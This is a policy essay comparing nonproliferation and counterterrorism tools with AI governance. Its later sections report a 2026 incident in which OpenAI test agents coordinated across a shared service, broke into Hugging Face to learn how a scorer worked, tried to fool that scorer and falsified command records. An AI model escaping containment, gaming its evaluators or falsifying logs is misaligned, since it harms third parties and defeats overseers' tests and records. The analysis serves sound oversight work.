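A government's orders stop at its border, so terrorists and smugglers can operate from whichever country has the weakest laws. They also don't sign treaties. Governments have therefore tried to reach them through the people and businesses that might supply them, such as factory owners, shipping companies, badly paid guards and banks. Four of these efforts have possible counterparts for AI.

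### The Khan network

On 4 October 2003 the *BBC China*, a German-flagged ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload. The containers held thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya's secret nuclear weapons programme, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023). The seller was A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who had spent years buying parts abroad for his own country's enrichment plants and later used the same contacts to sell the technology for profit. Iran and North Korea had mostly received second-hand Pakistani centrifuges, but Libya ordered a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which needed about a million parts. Khan also supplied Libya with a bomb design.

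The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* describes how Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan and waited for more than 20 years. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him shortly afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. His associates were not punished much more severely. Norway's defence research institute, FFI (2007), found that sentences in the completed trials ranged from fines to seven years in prison.

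Prosecutors struggled partly because many countries had no suitable law. The parts on the *BBC China* came from a factory in Malaysia, which at the time had no general law controlling exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.

Experts still argue about how much Khan's customers gained. RUSI notes that much of Libya's equipment barely left its packing crates, and that some of what Khan sold was so poor that he had to replace it. Like Aum's biologists, the Libyans acquired equipment without the skill to use it.

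### Resolution 1540

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004, under the chapter of the UN Charter that lets it bind every member. Khan was one reason, and American officials' worry about al-Qaeda was another. The United States had already given a draft to the other four permanent members in December 2003, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*.

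UN Security Council *Resolution 1540 (2004)* forbids states to help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires every state to make it a crime for such actors to make, acquire, move or use these weapons, or for anyone to finance those who try. States must also guard and account for related materials, police their borders, and control exports and goods in transit. The transit controls would have applied to Dubai, where Khan's network repacked its shipments.

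The resolution's definition of a non-state actor covers an engineer motivated by profit as well as a terrorist. It covers Khan only if he was acting on his own, as Pakistan maintained.

By November 2025, 185 countries had reported on their measures to comply with Resolution 1540 and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). These reports may describe laws that a country only plans to pass. The committee also keeps a table of each country's measures, but its *1540 Matrices* warns that these tables are not a tool for measuring compliance. Nobody therefore has a reliable figure for how many countries comply.

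Resolution 1540 calls for "appropriate" and "effective" laws without defining either word, and it sets no sanctions for countries that ignore it. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* adds that the 1540 Committee's experts can't approach a country uninvited or tell it which steps to take first. In 2011 the Security Council asked the committee to consider writing a technical guide. The committee approved one, on export controls, in 2025.

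Some countries did change their laws. Malaysia passed a strategic exports law in 2010, just before a nuclear security summit in Washington, so American pressure probably contributed. RUSI observes that nobody has since run a network quite like Khan's. The resolution may be partly responsible, but very few people have ever been in a position to sell a national enrichment programme.

### A duty to regulate dangerous models

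Beatrice Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, proposes either amending Resolution 1540 to cover AI or adopting a separate resolution on emerging technologies. She is mainly concerned with AI-enabled weapons such as the autonomous drones used in Libya, but a resolution could also require every country to regulate models that would help someone cause mass death.

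Such a resolution couldn't simply ban non-state actors from having dangerous models, because OpenAI and Google are non-state actors under the definition in Resolution 1540. No private company has a good reason to own a nerve agent weapon, but many have good reasons to build an advanced model. The 1540 rules on related materials are a better precedent. They let private firms handle dangerous goods but require governments to make those firms guard the goods, keep records and get permission to export them.

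Governments could apply similar rules to model weights. In *Closing the Gap*, Nathan Heath (2026) writes that export controls were temporarily imposed on Anthropic over two of its models in June 2026, so a government can treat a model as a controlled export. He also finds that international guidance on terrorists' use of AI is voluntary. The UN counterterrorism office's guide to assessing the risk, for example, places no obligations on developers.

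*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) contains the most developed proposal. An international organisation would certify jurisdictions whose own regulators enforce agreed standards, and leave those regulators to deal with companies. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries essential inputs such as advanced chips.

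Aviation has a similar system. The FAA judges whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards, and in 2021 it downgraded Mexico's rating. Mexican airlines couldn't add new routes to the United States until Mexico regained it more than two years later. The lost business gave Mexico a strong incentive to improve its regulator, and Resolution 1540 creates no such incentive.

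The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would be hard to enforce, because customs officers can't tell whether a company used an uncertified model to design a product. Denying chips would be easier, but it wouldn't affect models that already exist. If even one country let a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model, people everywhere could download them, whereas Khan's partners in weakly regulated countries still had to ship physical goods.

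James Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, writes that a few countries could reach an agreement more quickly and easily than the whole world could, but that other countries might see their rules as illegitimate. He suggests that the group commit to seeking a global agreement and let any country join that accepts the controls. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1990, when they pledged in a chemical weapons accord to seek a worldwide ban.

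The Security Council could bind every state at once, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoed the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among the sponsors of Resolution 1540, according to the record of the meeting that adopted it (UN Security Council, 2004). There is no such agreement on AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that UN members are divided over whether the Council should have any part in governing AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

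### Stopping shipments

In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying 15 North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. Yemen said it had bought them legally, the United States could find no law that allowed it to seize them, and the ship continued on its way. The following May, President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative.

The initiative is a set of promises with no treaty, headquarters or budget. The more than 100 countries that have endorsed it agree to use their existing powers to search suspicious ships and aircraft in their own territory, and to consider letting others board ships that fly their flag. The United States also negotiated agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries where many shipowners register their ships. If Panama or Liberia doesn't answer a request to board within two hours, the United States may go ahead.

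Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works, because governments keep most seizures secret. American officials presented the *BBC China* operation as an early success, but John Wolf, formerly the State Department's senior nonproliferation official, later said it was part of a separate effort. China has never joined. Searching a ship on the high seas still requires its flag state's consent or some other legal ground.

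Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for an AI-chip version of the initiative, though the United States already tries to stop chip smuggling. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Warehouse workers had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Reuters had reported in August that American officials were secretly placing location trackers in some shipments of AI servers.

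Officials could find smuggled chips the same way they found centrifuge parts on the *BBC China*. They knew which five containers to take off the ship because Western intelligence had informants inside Khan's network. Critics of the nuclear comparison often point out that chips emit no radiation, but this matters less for interdiction than it seems, because centrifuge parts don't emit radiation either.

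The chips' small size is a bigger problem. A version of Nvidia's H100 chip that plugs into an ordinary server weighs about 1.2 kg. The 29,000 chips needed to train a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days would weigh about 35 tonnes, without servers or packaging. One large cargo plane could carry them, or a smuggler could divide them among hundreds of small parcels.

To stop a shipment, a country also needs a law that the shipment breaks. Almost every country bans trade in nuclear weapons, but most have no reason to ban a shipment of chips just because the United States does. Malaysia is an exception. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export or tranship advanced American AI chips, under the same 2010 law that had closed the gap Khan's suppliers used. A country that has already built an export control office for Resolution 1540 can add chips to that office's work fairly cheaply.

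Even perfect interdiction would mainly hold back governments and companies, since terrorists are unlikely to buy thousands of chips.

### Paying to secure a rival's weapons

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its nuclear weapons were left in four new countries that could barely pay their soldiers. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its existing budget to help secure and destroy them. The resulting Cooperative Threat Reduction programme continued in Russia for more than two decades. By 2013 it had helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles and 33 submarines. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up all the nuclear weapons on their territory.

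In 1994, American specialists packed up about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium from a poorly guarded factory in Kazakhstan and flew it to the United States. This was enough for about 20 bombs by the IAEA's standard. This programme has the clearest results of the four measures, because anyone could count the missiles it destroyed. The evidence that it kept weapons from terrorists is less direct, since nobody knows who, if anyone, would otherwise have stolen them.

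Western governments also paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were less willing. The grants may have caused this, although scientists who already liked the West may have been more likely to apply.

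The programme wasted some money. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant in Siberia to dispose of fuel from scrapped missiles, but Russia used the fuel to launch satellites and the plant never opened. Russia also limited Americans' access to its most secret sites. It let the main agreement lapse in 2013, when it no longer needed the money and relations had worsened. The next year it ended most of the remaining nuclear security work.

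No one appears to have published a full AI version of this programme either. In such a version, richer countries would pay for better security at data centres abroad so that terrorists or criminals couldn't steal model weights. Destroying weapons has no good counterpart in AI, because no country thinks it has too many advanced models, whereas Russia had more missiles than it wanted. An inspector who watched someone delete a model also couldn't know whether that person had kept a copy.

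Security assistance is more promising, and Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of nuclear safety cooperation helps explain when it can work. As Hatz summarises it, Ding compared cases in which the United States shared, or failed to share, safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. One such technology is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Ding found that the technology's complexity and the countries' trust in each other mattered most. A country can explain a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complicated system requires engineers from both sides to work together, which may expose secrets about the weapons they are trying to protect.

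Some AI security measures are simple in this sense. An American company can tell a Chinese one that limiting outgoing connections makes weights harder to steal, without revealing anything about its own model. Jointly designing a secure chip or a system that detects dangerous requests would be much harder. China might suspect the Americans of adding a back door, and the Americans might worry that China would learn how to get around their defences. American spies might also prefer Chinese data centres to stay insecure.

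Helping poorer countries is easier to imagine, but trust can be a problem there too. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 9/11 helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. Pakistan wouldn't let Americans visit many of the sites, so they couldn't check how it had spent the money.

Access to chips might be a better incentive than cash. In 2024 Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, under a security agreement with the American and Emirati governments. G42 had already promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The deal was commercial and aimed mainly at China, but a similar one could require a data centre to guard against terrorists.

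### Rules for terrorists' money

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and after 9/11 they also gave it the task of stopping terrorist financing. It has about 40 members and works with more than 200 countries and territories through regional bodies. Its 40 recommendations for governments include making terrorist financing a crime, freezing terrorists' assets and requiring banks to identify their customers. Officials from other countries then visit to check each country's laws and whether it enforces them.

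Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list" and have to agree to an improvement plan. The worst go on a "black list", which in 2025 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The task force can't fine anyone, but its lists work because foreign banks become wary of customers in a listed country, and dealing with those customers gets slower and more expensive.

This pressure changes laws and sometimes enforcement. In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), the political scientist Julia Morse finds that listing made countries more likely to criminalise terrorist financing. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. In February 2020, days before the task force was due to review Pakistan's progress, a court there jailed Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, for financing terrorism.

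The effect on terrorism is much harder to show. The task force reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, but that 97% of those assessed had low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other businesses prevented crime. Attacks are also cheap. The 9/11 plot cost $400,000–500,000 over several years. The hijackers opened American bank accounts in their own names, and their transactions gave banks no reason to be suspicious.

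Rules against terrorist financing also harm honest people. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF paper that grey-listing reduces the flow of capital into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. In June 2025, half of the 24 countries and territories on the list were in Africa. Banks also drop customers who seem risky and bring in little profit. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported problems with banks, such as delayed transfers and closed accounts. Governments can misuse the rules as well. In 2020 Turkey cited the task force's standards when it passed a law that let the interior minister suspend the leaders of charities under investigation for terrorism.

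### Checking who uses AI

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed requiring cloud companies to keep records, verify the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and report suspicious training runs to the government. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024, but did not finalise it before President Biden left office. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose similar checks on chip buyers, in a framework that they say draws partly on the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing.

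A large training run should be harder to hide from these checks than a large sum of money. Someone who wants to avoid a bank's reports can split the money into many small deposits. Splitting a training run among ten cloud companies is much harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the connections between companies are slow. But a hacker running a finished model could divide a thousand agents among dozens of accounts, and none of the accounts would look unusual.

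A terrorist seeking advice needs even less computing, so the check would have to be on access to the model. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a government-issued identity document before using some of its advanced models. Such a check can exclude people the authorities already know about, and it makes others easier to trace after an attack. It would not exclude someone with a clean record, just as bank checks did not stop the hijackers. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in 2026 show that a determined company can get many accounts past a developer's checks.

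Heath proposes that AI laboratories, governments and technology platforms pool intelligence on how terrorists misuse models, including how they get around safeguards. A developer could then consider a customer's identity together with the pattern of their questions, since a biology student and a poisoner may start with the same question but are less likely to ask the same series of questions.

AI companies could also repeat the banks' mistakes. If a developer with 10 million customers wrongly rejected 1% of them, it would turn away 100,000 people. Many would probably lack passports or come from countries the company considered risky. A charity that had already lost its bank account might also lose its AI tools. An appeals process and limits on what each check covers would reduce the harm. For example, a developer could ask for identification only from people who want help with advanced virology.

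Of the four counterparts, customer checks depend least on agreement between the great powers. The United States could impose them on its own cloud companies and developers now, and a developer can start them without government involvement. They also rely on documents and records rather than physical detection. Interdiction can begin with a group of allies, but it depends heavily on finding the right shipment. Security assistance requires the recipient's consent, which is hardest to get from a rival.

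However, customer checks can't screen someone who runs an open-weight model at home. Requiring every country to regulate dangerous models could address this by restricting their publication, but the requirement would need support from both the United States and China, where most companies that publish such models are based.

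## Autonomous systems, private owners and general use

Governments' measures against smugglers and terrorist financiers are designed for cases where a person wants something dangerous and has to get it from somebody else. An AI system that escapes its operators doesn't fit this pattern, because the system itself is the danger. Companies, not governments, build the most capable systems, and they make money by getting as many people as possible to use them. Each of these differences from terrorism and nuclear weapons rules out some lessons for AI but not others, though critics sometimes treat the differences as invalidating both comparisons.

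### The attack on Hugging Face

A bomb doesn't act on its own. Terrorists do, but they are people, so the police can arrest them and governments can threaten them or negotiate with them, as Britain eventually did with the IRA. An AI agent can act without being a person. It pursues a goal in the sense that when something blocks one route to a result, it tries others, which need not imply that it is conscious. A guided missile does this in a limited way, but an AI agent can also write software and get help from other agents.

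The best-documented example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI wrote a technical report on it, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

OpenAI tested how well two of its models could break into software by giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

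OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and offline, but the agents shared a service for installing software, and on 8 July some began leaving messages in it. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board, and posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Hundreds worked on ways to fool the scorer. On 11 July about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have got perfect scores just by submitting the flags.

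The attack lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to other agents misbehaving on its own network, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the attack, which had begun nine days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported earlier signs. In May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

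The first accounts described the attack as a search for answers. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Wijk and colleagues studied 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that about 60% joined mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI system classified the agents, and the researchers had no time to check its work in detail. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused because it judged the attack malicious, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in.

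The right response depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they had only been looking for answers, hiding the answers better would have solved much of the problem. Agents that try to fool whoever grades them threaten the tests and records that a regulator or treaty inspector would rely on. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the researchers examined contained falsified records of commands. The experiments were small, and in the cases the researchers saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people.

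This evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the dates that the outside researchers could study and could remove confidential details from their report, though the researchers say they disclosed any important removals. The three researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. That model was one of the two that had carried out the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

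### Agency or poor engineering

Many security specialists blamed OpenAI, not the agents. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and Jake Williams of IANS Research called it a massive control failure, according to Lawfare. Haldar argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* that the underlying cause was a lack of basic engineering. He writes that a model can do nothing by itself, and that the surrounding software gives it tools and carries out its commands. That software should also keep its records where the agents can't alter them.

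Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was more worried by how the agents behaved. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) quotes Cotra, who had found the incident "far more severe than I expected", and writes that the agents showed a kind of selflessness that would make them a frightening opponent. In some experiments, agents had agreed to risk their own tasks or end their own runs so that others could learn something about the scorer.

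Poor engineering explains how the agents got out and partly explains why they tried. OpenAI found that it had rewarded similar behaviour during training. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing it, but it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The training process scored this as a success. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security. The agents still differ from bombs, which don't look for weaknesses in the security around them.

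Whether better engineering would be enough depends on how much of the behaviour it removes. In early experiments, OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software its customers get could make them more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. A hundredfold reduction would leave seven attacking agents instead of 700. Those seven would have had far less help from one another, but a single agent found the first working Hugging Face passwords and posted them for the rest.

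The usual argument for deterrence fails for autonomous agents, because nobody can imprison them and the threat of shutdown would mean little to agents that volunteer to end their own runs. Suicide bombers pose a similar problem, but the people who recruit and equip them can still fear arrest. Autonomous agents also weaken the case for relying on early warnings of a plot. On 11 and 12 July, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. A council that meets weekly could not have stopped that, although it might have acted on the signs from May and June.

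The best reply is that people and companies still run these systems, and the law can punish them for carelessness. An operator can also read the agents' written reasoning, retrain the model and switch everything off, which are powers no police force has over a terrorist group. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. This reply is strong while the agents run on computers their operator controls and somebody is watching, but it fails if a system is running somewhere its operator can't reach.

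### Insiders and nuclear weapons in storage

An insider threat is a person who has legitimate access to an organisation and uses it to do harm, as Klaus Fuchs did at Los Alamos. The agents resembled insiders more than outside intruders, since OpenAI had put them on its own computers and given them a shared password for the software service. Ordinary precautions against insiders would have helped. Careful employers give each person a separate password and only the access their job requires, and they review that access when the job changes. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports a similar criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, who said OpenAI had relied on one assessment at the start of the test when it should have done another each time the agents acquired a new ability.

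The comparison fails where a precaution depends on people acting independently. Two officers in a missile silo have to turn their keys together to launch. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to launch without orders, and they decided independently, the chance that both would be willing would be one in a million. Two copies of the same model are likely to make the same choice, so if one checks the other, the chance that both go wrong might stay close to one in 1,000. The outside researchers faced this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study what GPT-5.6 Sol had done. The FBI made a similar mistake in the late 1980s, when it assigned Robert Hanssen, who was secretly spying for Moscow, to a study of possible Soviet moles.

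An employer can learn some things about an agent more easily than about a person, because it can read the agent's reasoning and put it through thousands of trials before deploying it. Those trials can partly replace background checks, which are useless for an agent that started running an hour ago.

Another close comparison is with nuclear "surety", the American term for keeping nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks quotes this definition from a Defense Department handbook and argues that AI needs something similar. Surety depends on several safeguards that fail for different reasons. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion in one of them. After July 2026 OpenAI adopted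 the same principle and advised other organisations not to trust any one control.

The comparison works well for stored model weights and for decisions about who may start a risky test. It also shows that custody can fail through carelessness. In August 2007, American airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana. For about a day and a half, nobody noticed the missiles were missing.

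Surety works less well once a model is running. A bomb's safety devices have to survive fires and crashes, but the bomb itself doesn't test them for weaknesses. Suppose a barrier fails once in every 10,000 attempts. If 10,000 agents each try it once, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

The article in War on the Rocks reasonably concludes that surety is much easier for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI. However, its claim that the agents' task "was not impossible after all" is wrong. The impossible tasks remained so, and Wijk and colleagues never saw the agents find a general way to fool the scorer.

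### Private owners

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, a rule that the government first wrote down in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. The article in War on the Rocks compares this "sole authority" with the power of Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic to release models that might help others harm millions of people. It adds that the executives face fewer checks, since they answer to investors, while voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order.

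The phrase "sole authority" slightly exaggerates the executives' power. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, though he was reinstated within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. The episode still supports the article's underlying complaint, because employees and investors decided the outcome, not the public. Releasing a model also takes many people weeks of work, whereas a nuclear launch takes minutes, which is too fast for impeachment. Legal limits on releases would therefore have more time to work than limits on a president's power to launch.

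The US government owned the atomic bomb from the beginning. For a fee of one dollar, the chemical company DuPont built the reactors that made the bomb's plutonium, but the government owned them. The South China Morning Post contrasts this with a 2025 plan to combine the resources of government laboratories and technology companies, which in its view makes the state "a mere tenant". A president who wanted to direct AI development as Roosevelt directed the Manhattan Project would first need the companies' agreement or new legal powers.

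Private ownership also affects what the public learns. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish as much as it did about the July attack. Wijk and colleagues write that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, although they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with the legal power to enter wouldn't depend on an invitation. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents disobeyed users, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder, and it wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones.

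But private ownership doesn't prevent strict regulation. Companies own most American nuclear power stations, but they need a federal licence to operate a reactor, and government inspectors work permanently at the plants. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and it stayed shut for two years.

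Such regulators can also be too lenient. In 2001 the Commission suspected cracks at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977, but let the owner postpone an inspection until the following February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's lid. The Commission's own inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's costs.

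The history of civil nuclear power is an imperfect guide to how AI could get a regulator like this. The government already controlled the uranium and the expertise when it let companies into the business in the 1950s, so the companies accepted licences as a condition of entry. AI developers are already in business, and a licensing law would take away a freedom they now have. Airlines and drug makers were in the same position before they were regulated, and governments imposed much of that regulation only after people had died.

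Government took control faster in counterterrorism. Before 9/11, American airlines hired private contractors to screen passengers. About ten weeks after the attacks, Congress gave the job to a federal agency. The airlines still owned the planes and their reinforced cockpit doors, but had to follow government orders about them.

A government could go further and take over AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project under direct government control, and suggests this might be possible under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president compel companies to accept defence contracts. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides nationalisation into narrower questions, such as who holds the systems, who may use them and who decides on their release. A government can take over only some of these decisions,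 as it does when it decides whether a company may sell a medicine. Full nationalisation would move power from several unelected executives to one elected president, who would have a democratic mandate but hold more concentrated power.

### General use

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that many industries use for many kinds of work. Highly enriched uranium is not one, and most countries lose very little by doing without it. Broad limits on AI could deprive doctors, programmers and small businesses of a tool they use every day, and that loss belongs in the cost C of the break-even calculation.

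Suppose that restricting AI in general would cost $200 billion a year in lost benefits, and that restricting only a few very capable models would cost $2 billion. Suppose either measure would remove 10% of the risk of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. The narrow restriction is worthwhile if the yearly probability of catastrophe is above 2%. The general one would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 200%, which is impossible. If the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, the thresholds fall to 0.02% and 2%. These costs are invented, and a general restriction would probably remove more of the risk, but it would have to remove 100 times as much to have the same threshold as the narrow one.

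The obvious reply to this difference is that governments need to restrict only the most capable models. Developers sometimes do this themselves. According to War on the Rocks, Anthropic at first shared Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted users, so that they could repair software flaws. But the companies' business depends on distributing their models quickly and widely, according to the same article.

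Horowitz and Kahn write in AI Frontiers that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb changes how others treat it. The strategic value of AI, by contrast, increases gradually. This makes it harder to decide where to set a limit, because no single step corresponds to a first nuclear test. It also makes a limit easier to accept, because a company that stops just below it still has a valuable product. The exception is a race in which even a small lead matters a great deal.

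The July attack shows how hard it would be to decide which models to restrict. About 95% of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells to the public. Some of that gap may reflect how many agents OpenAI was running on each model. The two models are similar in size, so a limit based on size would probably have treated them alike. A limit on public releases would not have covered the research model, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

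Testing agents one at a time could miss some of what a model can do, because the agents together achieved things that Wijk and colleagues doubt any one of them could have done alone. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they had to work on a task. The same model might fall below a limit when a customer asks it for a recipe and above it when a thousand copies run for several days. A workable rule would have to cover models used inside companies and specify how many agents run together, for how long and with which safeguards.

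Chemical weapons are a better precedent here than nuclear ones, because chemistry, like AI, is in general use. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows this, but a government must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year. The rules for sarin, which has almost no peaceful use, are far stricter. A treaty can therefore control dangerous chemicals without restricting the whole industry. Dangerous and harmless uses of AI are harder to separate when one model serves both, though a developer that runs the model on its own computers can apply different rules to different requests.

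### Which inferences survive

In the table, "defeated" means the difference removes the reason for applying a lesson to AI, and "weakened" means the lesson still applies in part or needs more measures.

| Inference | Drawn from | Systems that act | Private owners | General use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders should give the danger regular attention | Terrorism | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| The threat of punishment deters attackers | Both | Defeated for AI systems, intact for people | Intact | Intact |
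| Agencies can stop attacks by pooling warnings | Terrorism | Weakened: an attack can develop within hours | Weakened: companies hold the evidence | Weakened: harmless use can look the same |
| Checks on customers keep out dangerous people | Terrorism | Defeated for loss of control, intact for misuse | Intact | Weakened: most customers are innocent |
| Withholding an ingredient limits who can build the danger | Nuclear weapons | Weakened: an escaped system could use other people's chips | Intact | Weakened: the same chips have many ordinary uses |
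| Inspectors can verify a treaty | Nuclear weapons | Weakened: agents may falsify records | Weakened: governments must compel companies to cooperate | Defeated for AI in general, weakened for the largest developers |
| Locks and guards keep the danger under control | Nuclear weapons | Weakened: agents look for flaws | Weakened: protection depends on each company | Defeated for published weights, weakened for models that companies run for customers |
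| A regulator can license private operators | Nuclear power | Weakened: harm can occur during testing | Intact | Weakened: somebody has to draw the line |
| Reports of near misses prevent accidents | Nuclear power | Intact | Weakened unless the law requires them | Intact |
| Backups and emergency plans limit the damage | Both | Intact | Weakened: companies tend to spend too little | Intact |
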